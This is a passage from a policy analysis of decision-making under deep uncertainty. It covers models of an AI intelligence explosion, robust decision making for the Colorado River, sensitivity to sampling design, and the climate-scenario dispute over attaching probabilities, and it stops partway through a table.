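Even if everyone knew the right equation and the exact value of r, the date of an explosion would still depend on when researchers happened to find each improvement. Li and colleagues study this kind of randomness. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and more often as AI gets better. Using the GovAI paper's central values and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, they calculate when the model reaches infinity:

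| Size of each improvement | Average wait (months) | Middle 90% of waits (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

Good and bad luck largely cancel out when progress consists of many small improvements, but a single delay can add months when progress depends on a few breakthroughs. Nobody knows what size of improvement to assume, and Li and colleagues offer the figures as illustrations rather than forecasts. In their model, randomness does not affect whether an explosion happens, which depends only on whether r exceeds 1.

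Uncertainty about r has a different effect. Li and colleagues take a published 90% range for r, from about 0.73 to 2.09, and fit a bell curve to it on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. In those cases, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten.

The average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain in all of these cases, because values of r just above 1 produce enormous waits and are probable enough to keep the average from being finite. In the six-month example, the model reaches infinity after about 55 months at r = 1.2, after 73 years at r = 1.01, and after more than 700 years at r = 1.001. Analysts should therefore report medians and percentiles for such a model, because the average from a simulation would tend to keep rising as they added runs.

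The distinction matters to a government because evidence can reduce the uncertainty about r but not the uncertainty due to luck. In the model with doubling-sized improvements, the relative uncertainty about the remaining wait stays the same however close the explosion is. Even with r known exactly, there is a 14% chance of reaching infinity within the first year. A government that needs twelve months to respond would have to accept that risk or start earlier.

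A single Monte Carlo chart usually mixes the effect of luck with the effect of r. Analysts can separate them by fixing r, running the simulation many times to measure the spread due to luck, and then repeating this for other values of r. Neither step tests whether the equation is right.

### Choosing, averaging or reporting every equation

Suppose that under three rival equations, the chance that AI arrives before the ministry's safeguard is 60%, 30% and 5%. With the costs used earlier, the ministry should build now if the chance is above 1/2, build in stages if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and wait if it is below 1/6. Each equation therefore leads to a different plan.

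The ministry could choose one equation. Critics could then check every assumption, and later evidence could show that the forecast was wrong. Choosing one is reasonable when it has passed tests that its rivals failed, as in much of engineering, but no intelligence-explosion model has passed such a test. The choice also hides the dispute from the minister, who sees only "60%" and has no reason to ask what the other equations would have given.

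Averaging the three forecasts with equal weights gives about a 32% chance that AI arrives early, and the ministry builds in stages. Officials need a single probability like this to compare expected costs. The squared error of the averaged forecast is also never larger than the average of the separate squared errors. If AI arrives early, the averaged forecast has a Brier score of 0.47, while the three forecasts average 0.52 (lower is better).

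The weights are hard to choose. With weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the chance becomes 53%, and the ministry builds now. Weighting every published model equally is not neutral either. Tadepalli notes that Forethought's papers and the AI Futures Model all build on the same type of growth equation, so equal weighting would give that equation extra weight merely because several teams used it. If one equation gives an explosion in 19 months and another gives none, there is no average date, so analysts have to average the probabilities of an explosion by each date instead.

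Reporting each equation's result separately avoids the need for weights and shows whether the dispute matters. If the three chances were 60%, 70% and 90%, the ministry would build now under all of them and wouldn't need to settle the dispute. But when the recommendations differ, as they do here, the minister can't decide from a list of results alone. The list can also give an equation that hardly anyone believes the same prominence as a serious one, and it still omits any equation nobody has written down.

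The ministry should first report the results of each equation separately, and average them only if they lead to different plans. It should then publish the weights and show how much they would have to change to alter the decision. This lets ministers and critics see the judgement behind the weights, which is much harder to find if the ministry averages the results at the start.

### Evidence that could separate the equations

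In Tadepalli's model, better measurements of how fast efficiency grows would help most. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. But these percentages depend on the model's equations, so the same measurements might be less useful if another equation is right.

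Evidence about bottlenecks could test the equations. In Tadepalli's model, with his central value for how well tasks substitute for one another, automating 26% of research tasks can raise total research capacity to at most about 2.2 times the human level, however cheap AI labour becomes. At 50%, the limit is about 5.9 times. If a company measured a much larger gain at the same level of automation, either the equation or the substitution value would be wrong. The test requires good measurements of both the automated share and the gain. Estimates of coding uplift vary widely, which suggests the gain will be hard to measure.

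Generation times are easier to observe. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their training cycles take, including the initial training and the later reinforcement learning. If cycles kept shrinking, the usual equation could remain accurate for longer, but if they stopped shrinking at three months, analysts would have good reason to switch to a model with a minimum generation time.

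Companies could also run experiments in which teams of AI agents get the same software problem and the same computing budget for tests, but the number of agents varies. This would show how much extra research labour helps when hardware stays fixed. Historical data can't show this cleanly because staff and computing power grew together.

Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. A short record of growth can't distinguish that curve from one that does reach infinity in finite time. Because the available measures are rough, values near the threshold between the two are especially hard to tell apart.

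Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer would need to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. They make the task easier by assuming that the observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting pace and the exact acceleration to test for. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs to see nine, which takes about 17 months and most likely leaves one to three months. In both cases, a government that needs a year to respond would be too late if it waited for the result.

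## Water planning: what happens when the sampling is changed

In the ministry's small model, changing only the scale on which the analysts spread their runs raised the share of failures from 14% to 44%. Water planners have used robust decision making longer than almost anyone, and several teams have repeated their analyses with different sampling to see whether the results change.

### 23,508 futures for the Colorado River

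The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026). The Bureau is the federal agency that manages the river's great dams. A compact of 1922 divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between an Upper Basin of four states and a Lower Basin of three, and a treaty of 1944 gives Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot, and is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

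Planners used to generate futures by replaying the historical record. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) describes this practice, called the Index Sequential Method, which was used for the river's 2007 operating guidelines. Each future starts in a different year of the record and continues in the original order, returning to the beginning when the record runs out. A century of measurements therefore gives a hundred futures, but none can contain a year drier than the driest on record.

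In 2010 the Bureau and the seven states began a study of whether the river could meet its obligations until 2060. The Bureau first asked RAND to try out robust decision making on the river, then used it for the study itself. The team combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which makes 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from four sources:

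| Source of flow sequences | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measured flows, replayed | 103 | 5% |
| Flows reconstructed from tree rings, replayed | 1,244 | 64% |
| Measured flows, rearranged to follow wet and dry spells in the tree rings | 500 | 26% |
| Climate-model projections | 112 | 6% |

These proportions reflect how much data was available, not anyone's view of the odds. The tree-ring record covered 1,244 years, so replaying it from every starting year gave 1,244 sequences, while only 112 climate projections were available. A failure rate calculated over the whole ensemble would mostly reflect the climate of the past twelve centuries.

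The Bureau's simulation then worked through each future one month at a time. The team focused on two tests. The Upper Basin had to deliver at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Lower Basin, averaged over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the main Lower Basin reservoir, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

Scenario discovery showed that the Lower Basin was at risk when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions appear in the historical record. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, they could occur even with up to 5% more rain and snow than in the past.

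The Upper Basin's main failure condition, a lasting decline in supply, appeared only in the climate projections, which made up 6% of the flow sequences. Replaying history more times would not have revealed it.

### What the planners did with the results

People with a stake in the river put together four packages of measures, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One package emphasised reliable supply and another the environment. A third combined all the measures from those two, and the fourth included only the measures they shared. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set thresholds, the manager bought the next measure on the package's list, so the same package could cost far more in a dry future than in a wet one.

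In futures with declining supply, the reliability package and the all-inclusive package did the most to keep Lake Mead above the critical level, at a cost of $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. Every package still left some regret, with too little investment in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, but all were more balanced than doing nothing or buying everything at the start.

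RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists conservation in cities, conservation on farms, and groundwater desalination as measures that helped consistently. The basin's managers later developed the least-regret measures. They might have chosen conservation anyway, but their decision is still better evidence of practical use than the British government has published for its AI scenarios.

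In 2015 Evan Bloom of RAND's graduate school extended the analysis by asking how likely a severe decline would have to be before the plans changed. At a probability of about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the basin would need more drastic ones, such as water markets or new pricing. On one path in Bloom's schedule, the basin adds 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030 and then checks the evidence. If the evidence points to a severe decline, the total has to exceed 3.6 million acre-feet a year in the following decade.

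The method is now part of the official process for setting the river's rules after 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation published the draft, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), in January and the final version in July. In *P26 DEIS Appendix E*, the Bureau explains that it chose a non-probabilistic approach because scientists expect drying but do not agree on how likely any given sequence of flows is.

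However, ENR's *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams* reports that the draft EIS compares plans by how often reservoir levels stay above certain thresholds. This frequency is a share of runs, so it still depends on the sampling design.

### The same river, sampled four ways

Analysts sometimes call an exploratory design "scenario-neutral" if it varies every input independently and evenly, so that no combination is favoured. In a 2020 study of Colorado's part of the Upper Colorado River Basin, Quinn and colleagues questioned whether such designs are neutral. As Eos reports, they simulated drought for hundreds of water-rights holders and repeated the analysis with four sampling designs. One used climate projections and another reconstructions of the distant past. The other two were centred on the conditions of the past century and were meant to be neutral.

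In Colorado, older water rights generally take priority, so a modest change in flow can leave one farm untouched and another dry. Quinn and colleagues found that both the pattern of shortages among users and the list of factors planners should monitor could differ starkly between sampling designs. DMDU Society's *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) concludes from this that no design is strictly neutral, and that analysts should explore several designs just as they explore several futures.

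Changing the ranges that analysts sample can change which factors they tell the ministry to monitor, even if its equation, T = 7d + g, stays the same. When the doubling time d ranges from 2 to 12 months and the lag g from 0 to 24, the doubling time accounts for about 90% of the variance in T, so the analysts would tell the ministry to track AI progress. If they narrow d to between 3.5 and 4.5 months and leave g alone, the lag accounts for about 92%, and they would recommend tracking how quickly companies adopt AI instead.

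Treating the inputs as independent also affects the result. If fast progress always goes with short lags, so that d and g rise together from the bottom of their ranges to the top, waiting fails in 23% of runs instead of 14%. If fast progress always goes with long lags, waiting never fails, because T is at least 38 months. All three ensembles use the same range for each input, so the ranges alone don't show which one was used.

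Water planning involves such connections too, because higher temperatures reduce crop yields and therefore the value of irrigation water. *Untangling Robust Decision Outcomes Given Correlations in Climatic and Economic Parameters* studies dams around Lake Tana in Ethiopia and repeats the sampling with correlations of 0, 30, 60 and 90% between temperature and several other inputs. Analysts who don't know how strongly two inputs are connected can do the same and report whether the recommendation changes.

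### Scores that change and rankings that mostly don't

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how sampling affects the robustness scores of plans and, separately, how it affects their ranking. They used the Lake Problem, a standard test case about a town that releases phosphorus into a lake. Polluting is profitable, but above a certain level of phosphorus the lake deteriorates sharply. A plan sets how much pollution the town allows in each of the next 100 years. The model has five uncertain inputs: the average and the variability of natural pollution, the rates at which the lake removes and recycles phosphorus, and the discount rate for future income.

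An optimisation algorithm produced 4,611 plans, and the team tested them with three designs:

| Design | How it places the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Diverse | In clusters around four very different futures, as climate studies often do |
| Targeted | Along a line from the best values of all the inputs to the worst |
| Uniform | Evenly across the whole range of inputs |

They created 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios each and calculated three results for each plan: the highest phosphorus level, the share of time below the danger level, and the economic benefit. They then converted these results into robustness scores using 11 formulas, including the average result, the worst result, minimax regret, and the share of scenarios with an acceptable result.

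The choice of design usually changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10%. The clustered design differed most from the other two, because four clusters can miss a whole range of outcomes when the lake has a sharp threshold. Scores for economic benefit, which changes smoothly with the inputs, were more stable.

The rankings changed much less. McPhail and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, which was high for most formulas. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs of plans ranked in the same order under both designs, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

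The exceptions included formulas that measure how lopsided or peaked the results are, which could rank plans quite differently under different designs. Rankings by the best result also became unstable when plans were judged on the share of time below the danger level. Almost every plan scores 100% on this measure in some favourable future, so nearly all of them tie, and a single plan dropping to 99% changes tau a lot.

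This is reassuring for a planner who needs to choose between plans and doesn't care about the score itself. But tau describes the whole ranking, and a decision-maker usually wants only the top plan. The 4,611 plans form about 10.6 million pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.9 would mean that the plans in about 530,000 of those pairs had switched order, possibly including the best two.

The rankings were probably also stable because McPhail and colleagues judged plans on one result at a time. A plan that allows less pollution will lead to less phosphorus in nearly every future, however the analysts sample them. By contrast, none of the ministry's plans is best in every future. If AI is early in 14% of runs, waiting ranks first on average cost, followed by building in stages and then building now. If AI is early in 44% of runs, building in stages ranks first, followed by building now and then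 waiting. Two of the three pairs of plans change order, so tau is −0.33.

McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to apply only to their case. They also cite an earlier experiment on airport planning in which the ranking did reverse. A fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost when the range was wide enough to include futures that required flexibility.

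### Changing the distributions in Ethiopia

Another team tested how the choice of distribution affects a complete robust decision making study, using reservoirs in Ethiopia. They drew the climate inputs from a uniform distribution and from a bell curve, then repeated both with wider ranges, and treated two economic inputs similarly. For each version, they scored every reservoir plan on its net economic value and on how much of farmers' demand for water it met. They measured robustness by regret and by the share of futures in which a plan performed acceptably, then ran scenario discovery on the most robust plan.

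The wider ranges gave lower robustness scores, and the choice of distribution could change the failure conditions that scenario discovery found. The second result is more troubling for exploratory analysts, because they often present failure conditions as the part of their work that doesn't depend on probabilities. The team recommends wide, uniform distributions.

That advice helps analysts find failures, because a bell curve puts few runs near the ends of a range, where plans often fail. It does not make the scores more accurate, and wider ranges do not always lower them. If the ministry's analysts raised the upper end of the range of doubling times from 12 months to 22, they would add only futures in which waiting works, so the failure share would fall from 14% to 7% and waiting would look more robust.

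### Where the weights are

These results make sense once we write out what a typical robustness score calculates. Let f(x) be a plan's performance in future x, and let p(x) be how densely the design places runs around x. The average over a large number of runs approaches

R = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

If p(x) were the probability of each future, the same formula would give the plan's expected performance. The sampling design sets the weights in the average, even if the analysts say they have assigned no probabilities. The same is true of the share of runs in which a plan succeeds, which is the average when f(x) is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

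If plan X performs at least as well as plan Y in every future, no choice of p(x) can give Y the higher average. But if each plan does better in some futures, the ranking depends on how many runs sample the futures that favor each one. Before examining the sampling design, analysts can check whether any future in the ensemble reverses the order of their two best plans. If none does, only a future outside the ensemble could reverse it.

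Worst-case scores and minimax regret don't depend on p(x) in this way, because adding copies of a mild future doesn't change the worst one. They depend on the limits of the ranges. The 14% and 44% designs have the same limits, so the ministry's minimax regret choice is the same under both.

The boundary between futures where a plan works and futures where it fails, such as the ministry's line at 7d + g = 36, doesn't depend on p(x). But analysts can see the boundary only where they have runs on both sides of it. In the ensemble where fast progress always came with long lags, every run fell on the same side of the line, so scenario discovery could not have found it.

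The boxes found by scenario discovery also depend on the sampling design. PRIM cuts away slices according to the share of failing runs, so more runs in one corner can change which slice it removes first. This would explain how the distributions in Ethiopia affected the failure conditions even if the true boundary did not move. To check for this, analysts can calculate the coverage and density of a box from one design using runs from another. They can also add runs near the box's edges to test them directly.

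### How many runs are enough

Large ensembles are a burden when negotiators want to try out their own plans and see results quickly. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, developed tools for the Colorado negotiations, including a way to test whether a smaller ensemble would be enough. *Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis* (2024) describes the procedure. The analysts rank the plans using the full ensemble, then rank them again using smaller sets of scenarios drawn from it, and measure how closely the rankings agree. They also measure how well each smaller set fills the space of possible inputs.

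The number of runs needed depends on how close the plans are in cost. The ministry's exploratory failure share of 14.4% is just below the 16.7% at which building in stages becomes cheaper than waiting. A random sample of 100 runs has roughly a one-in-four chance of ranking these two plans wrongly. With 1,000 runs, the chance is about 2%. For waiting and building now, 100 runs will almost always be enough, because their order changes only at 30%.

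If a smaller set of scenarios agrees with the full ensemble, that is useful evidence about sampling error, but the smaller set is still limited by the full set's design. If the full Colorado ensemble had contained only replayed history, a well-chosen tenth of it could have reproduced the ranking perfectly and still missed the Upper Basin's main failure condition. McPhail and colleagues likewise found that the number of scenarios usually mattered less than their placement, although they compared only sets of 20 to 100. An analyst who can do 10,000 runs may therefore learn more from five designs of 2,000 runs each than from one design of 10,000.

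### Applying the method to AI governance

People interested in AI governance have been proposing the use of these methods for several years. One detailed proposal would simulate governments, companies, civil society groups and individual users as separate agents, each with its own goals and rules of behaviour. Software would then search tens of thousands of futures for policies that work across them. The proposal sketches how this might apply to fairness in AI systems and to existential risk, but it describes the sketches as rough and preliminary and doesn't include a working model.

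MTAIR, a project that maps the arguments about risks from advanced AI, planned to collect probabilities from experts and use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate, for example, the chance of a particular catastrophe. Robust decision making could use the same model, but it leaves probabilities until the end, whereas MTAIR would need the experts' probabilities before it could produce its main result.

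Another proposal, from August 2026, is for software or a consultancy to serve AI policy organisations. Its author reported having seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance. Wossnig's tax study comes close, but it doesn't search for combinations of inputs that make a policy fail.

A full study for the ministry would need the same four elements as the Colorado study: uncertain inputs, candidate plans, a model connecting them, and measures of success. It should also use rival sampling designs, as Quinn and colleagues did. One could centre on METR's recent trend, another on the much slower spread of earlier technologies, and a third on the ranges that forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil consider possible. If building in stages ranked first under all of them, the ministry would not need to agree on a design. Otherwise, it would know which disagreement about the design affected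 the choice of plan.

Building the model would be much harder for AI than it was for the river. Planners on the Colorado could all use the Bureau's simulation, which rests on the fact that water flowing into a reservoir must stay there or leave. AI progress has no comparable constraint, and competing equations give different answers about whether automated research speeds up or peters out. An AI study would have to run several models and, as with rival designs, make sure the result doesn't depend on how many runs come from each.

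AI forecasters also have less data. METR's trend had 11 data points when forecasters used it for *AI 2027*, while the river's planners had a century of measurements and more than twelve centuries of tree rings. Even so, the planners missed the Upper Basin's problem until they added climate models. An AI ensemble built only from past trends would have the same limitation as replayed river flows, and nobody has a well-tested physical model to correct it.

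The rules also change faster in AI policy than in water planning. The Colorado study could take the 1922 compact as given and vary only how the reservoirs operated, but a government studying AI may rewrite its laws several times within the planning period, partly because of the study. Companies, unlike a river, can also respond to the study. The August proposal warns that AI companies could use a published model to predict what policy organisations will do and reach officials before those organisations do.

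Adaptive plans like the Colorado packages might help with some of this, if officials can find something reliable to measure. Suppose the ministry can build a rushed version of its safeguard in 18 months. It times the first doubling of AI's abilities and starts the rushed version if that doubling takes less than 5.14 months, because waiting can fail below that threshold. Across the original exploratory ranges, the ministry starts the rushed version in 31% of runs and is late in about 1%, compared with 14% if it only waits.

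The rule does less well if the equation is wrong. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the safeguard is late in about 8% of runs. In some of those runs, the rushed build starts but takes too long, and in others it never starts, because the ministry worked out the 5.14-month threshold from steady doublings. The rule also assumes that officials can see the first doubling when it happens. Lake Mead's level is easy to check, but an AI company may keep its best system secret for months, and the August proposal warns that such signals may appear only when it is already time to act.

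## Climate scenarios and the dispute over attaching probabilities

The Bureau of Reclamation didn't need probabilities for the Colorado River because the same team generated the futures and tested plans against them. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, writes scenarios for thousands of users it never meets. In its 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the IPCC set out 40 possible paths for greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were more likely. Climate researchers have argued about that decision ever since, and the British government later made the same decision about its AI scenarios.

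### Forty scenarios and no odds

Six computer models produced the 40 scenarios, which belong to four storylines:

| Storyline | Main features |
|---|---|
| A1 | Fast economic growth, regions that become more alike, and a population that peaks in mid-century. Three versions rely mostly on fossil fuels (A1FI), mostly on other energy (A1T) or on a balance of the two (A1B) |
| A2 | Self-reliant regions, a growing population, and slow technical change |
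| B1 | The same population as A1, with cleaner technology, a service economy and worldwide cooperation |
| B2 | Local solutions, moderate economic growth, and a population that grows more slowly than in A2 |

None of the scenarios includes new policies to limit climate change. The IPCC reasoned that some uncertainty comes from what modellers leave out through lack of knowledge, and that nobody can quantify this uncertainty.

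Within months, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, gives his own account of the dispute in *Climate Change* (Schneider, 2006). At an IPCC meeting in Marrakech, nearly all the report's authors defended calling six illustrative scenarios "equally sound". Schneider thought this didn't help a minister who has to weigh global warming against housing, security and clean water. He argued that if scientists won't give odds, politicians will have to guess what the scientists think the odds are. He accepted that the odds would be subjective and might deserve little confidence. He also accepted that a single exact scenario has practically no chance of coming true, so he wanted odds for groups of scenarios.

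One of his examples was a ten-kilometre asteroid. An impact would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but it isn't our main concern because the odds are about one in 100 million a year. The example is a good argument that odds matter, but a weaker one that scientists can supply them for emissions. Geologists can count past impacts, but there is no comparable record for estimating the odds of different emissions paths this century.

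Schneider also asked his lecture audiences who thought egalitarian sharing (B1) was more probable than "business as usual/personal gain" (A1FI). Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen did. The wording encouraged that answer, and ranking two scenarios doesn't show that either is likely. Someone who gave A1FI a 3% chance and B1 a 1% chance would have voted with the majority.

Two months after Schneider's first article, Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC report, replied to him in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on social choices that people make only once. They concluded that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

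Their argument rules out probabilities based on frequencies, but Schneider was asking for degrees of belief, which people readily state about elections even though each election also happens only once. A more serious difficulty is that governments can change emissions after reading the forecast, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what astronomers publish about it.

Schneider was right that readers would assign their own probabilities, although the first to do so were scientists. Fifteen days after the reply appeared, *Science* published a paper by Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper that estimated probabilities for future warming. They quote the IPCC's refusal to name a most likely scenario and then treat 35 of its scenarios as equally likely (Wigley 2001).

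As with the British AI scenarios, the probabilities that come from equal weighting depend on how the possibilities were divided. Three of the six illustrative scenarios belong to A1, so weighting the six equally gives A1 a 50% chance, while weighting the four storylines equally gives it 25%. A1 was split into three versions to study energy technology, not to reflect how likely it was.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

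Climate researchers later adopted a new set of pathways, named after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100. The highest was RCP8.5. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, reports that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies focused on it and that people often called it "business as usual". That phrase suggests a likely outcome if governments do little, so it works as a vague probability estimate that nobody has to defend or can score.

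In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that RCP8.5, which assumed roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, was a highly unlikely worst case. They wanted more attention to paths that lead to about 3°C of warming, and wanted experts to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. A1FI, which Schneider's audiences preferred to B1, describes a similar world, in which the carbon dioxide concentration triples. Without probabilities, some readers had treated the scenarios as equally likely, and others had treated the most extreme one as the default.

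Some climate scientists disliked the article. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that an opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on a similar argument by Hausfather. This is a reason to state such estimates carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this achieved much.

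In their reply, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the likeliest scenarios and that the IPCC should also consider lower ones. But they rejected a single set of best-estimate probabilities, because flood defences take years to plan and can last more than 50 years, and sea-level rise is very uncertain after 2050. A city that prepares only for the likely range may face expensive changes later. Calling RCP8.5 unlikely is itself a rough judgement of probability, so the two sides agreed more than it seemed. They disagreed about whether experts should go on to produce one full set of probabilities.

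How to treat a high-emissions path also depends on who will use it. The US Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007) distinguishes people who adapt to climate change from people who decide whether to limit it. An engineer designing a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions and can reasonably expect governments to respond to severe warming, so she can give the highest paths less attention. A government deciding on climate policy has to look at what would happen without that policy. If its analysts leave out high emissions because they expect strict limits, the government could decide that the limits are unnecessary based on an analysis that assumes them.

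A forecast might give a low chance of disaster because it assumes that governments will stop dangerous training runs. An AI ministry would make the same mistake if it used that forecast as evidence that stopping them is unnecessary. A hospital could still use the forecast to plan its staffing.

### Why a scenario database is not a random sample

The number of scenarios collected for the IPCC's assessments rose from four for the first to 1,184 for the fifth. In *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights*, Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues (2022) explain why it is wrong to report medians and percentages from such a large set as if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible futures.

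Modelling teams choose whether to submit their scenarios to a database. If one team submits 300 of a database's 500 runs, its model supplies 60% of the runs behind any percentage an analyst calculates from the full set, however good the model is. Teams also study what funders and governments ask about. A database can therefore hold many scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C and few with moderate emissions, or many about cleaner energy supply and few about using less energy. If a large share of scenarios meet the 2°C target, that may show only that many people wanted to know how to meet it.

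The models that can solve a problem also differ from those that can't. Guivarch and colleagues note that only the most optimistic models, which find lower costs, have reported ways to reach the strictest targets. In this invented example, three models estimate the cost of each target as a share of world output:

| Model | Limit of 2°C | Limit of 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% |
| B | 2% | No solution |
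| C | 4% | No solution |
| Average of the available results | 2.3% | 2% |

The stricter target looks cheaper on average, although it costs twice as much in the only model that can reach it.

A feature that appears in most scenarios may come from an assumption the models share. *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) notes that scenarios that keep warming below 2°C overwhelmingly depend on removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, often by burning plants for energy and storing the resulting carbon. The paper attributes this as much to the models' structure and assumptions as to the value of the technology. It raises the concern that such results have shaped how governments frame international targets.

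The same caution applies to any future database of AI scenarios. A few organisations would probably write most of the scenarios, and people who expect dramatic change have more reason to write them.

Guivarch and colleagues recommend that analysts first decide what the collection is for, then remove scenarios with errors or with figures that contradict recent history. For its 2018 report on 1.5°C, for example, the IPCC checked scenarios against actual emissions in 2010. But analysts should not remove unlikely, high-risk futures just because they look odd, since a study of risk may depend on them.

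The analysts should then look for models, assumptions or targets that the collection over- or under-represents. They can add missing scenarios, change the weights, or use regression to adjust for optimistic models, and they should report any remaining imbalance. Guivarch and colleagues define bias as a departure from the mix analysts want for their purpose, because nobody knows the true mix of futures. A corrected collection may therefore be well balanced for comparing the costs of two targets but still give no probability of meeting either.

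After that, analysts can study the whole collection or pick a few scenarios from it. Guivarch and colleagues suggest that those who pick should state their criterion, such as whether the scenarios are desirable, plausible or different from one another. Cross-impact balance analysis, the consistency check described earlier, is one way to judge plausibility. When researchers applied it to the IPCC's scenarios of 2000, they found that the four storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented some highly consistent futures. Guivarch and colleagues also ask modellers to publish their inputs and outputs in a common format, and users to check what a collection omits before relying on it.

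### The weights implied by a choice

People who favour attaching probabilities to scenarios point out that decisions imply probabilities even when a report omits them. If a city refuses to pay 10 million for a wall that would prevent a possible loss of 40 million, it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 25%. Critics can ask whether that figure is reasonable even if the mayor never thought about it.

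In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose someone can rank every pair of options, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and meets a few other consistency conditions. Savage proved that this person chooses as if they had assigned a probability and a value to every outcome, and then picked the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

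Inconsistent odds can also cost money. Suppose an official would pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if AI automates coding before 2030, and another £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it doesn't. If the official buys both, they pay £120 and collect £100 whatever happens. Stating the two probabilities would have exposed the mistake, because 60% and 60% add up to more than 100%.

Investors have a more practical need for probabilities. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) argues that an asset's price depends on the expected value of its future income, which nobody can calculate without them. It adds that policymakers need to know whether a scenario is a remote danger or an immediate one.

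These are strong arguments for checking what odds a decision implies, but they don't establish that experts should publish one precise set of probabilities. A single choice implies only a range. With the costs used earlier, a ministry that builds its safeguard in stages is acting as if the chance of early AI were between 1/6 and 1/2. Savage's theorem also assumes a person who can already rank every pair of options, which a divided cabinet often can't do, and it permits any consistent set of probabilities, including unreasonable ones.

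### What a single number can hide

Nakicenovic returned to the dispute in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004), written with Robert Lempert of RAND and two others. They accept that probabilities work well for many problems, but worry that officials will treat a number based on thin evidence as a measurement, and then spend too much on the futures it makes look likely. They also expect officials to give the most credence to experts whose probabilities suit the officials' own values. Asking experts to agree on one distribution creates a further problem, because it encourages them to concentrate on whatever they can measure best.

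A forecaster may give a precise probability while assuming that their own view of the world is right. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review by Collins, reports that the political forecasters in psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study almost always did this. Suppose a forecaster gives early AI a 70% chance if their theory is correct and 20% if it isn't, and has 60% confidence in the theory. The overall probability is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%, but a forecaster who ignores their doubt about the theory would report 70%.

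Some analysts respond to ignorance by giving every value in a range the same weight. But the result depends on how they describe the range, as the ministry's small model showed. Growth rates and doubling times give another example. An economy that grows by 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and one that grows by 7% a year doubles in about 10. Suppose an analyst knows only that growth will be constant and somewhere between those rates:

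| Analyst spreads the weight evenly over | Chance of doubling within 20 years | Median growth rate | Growth over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
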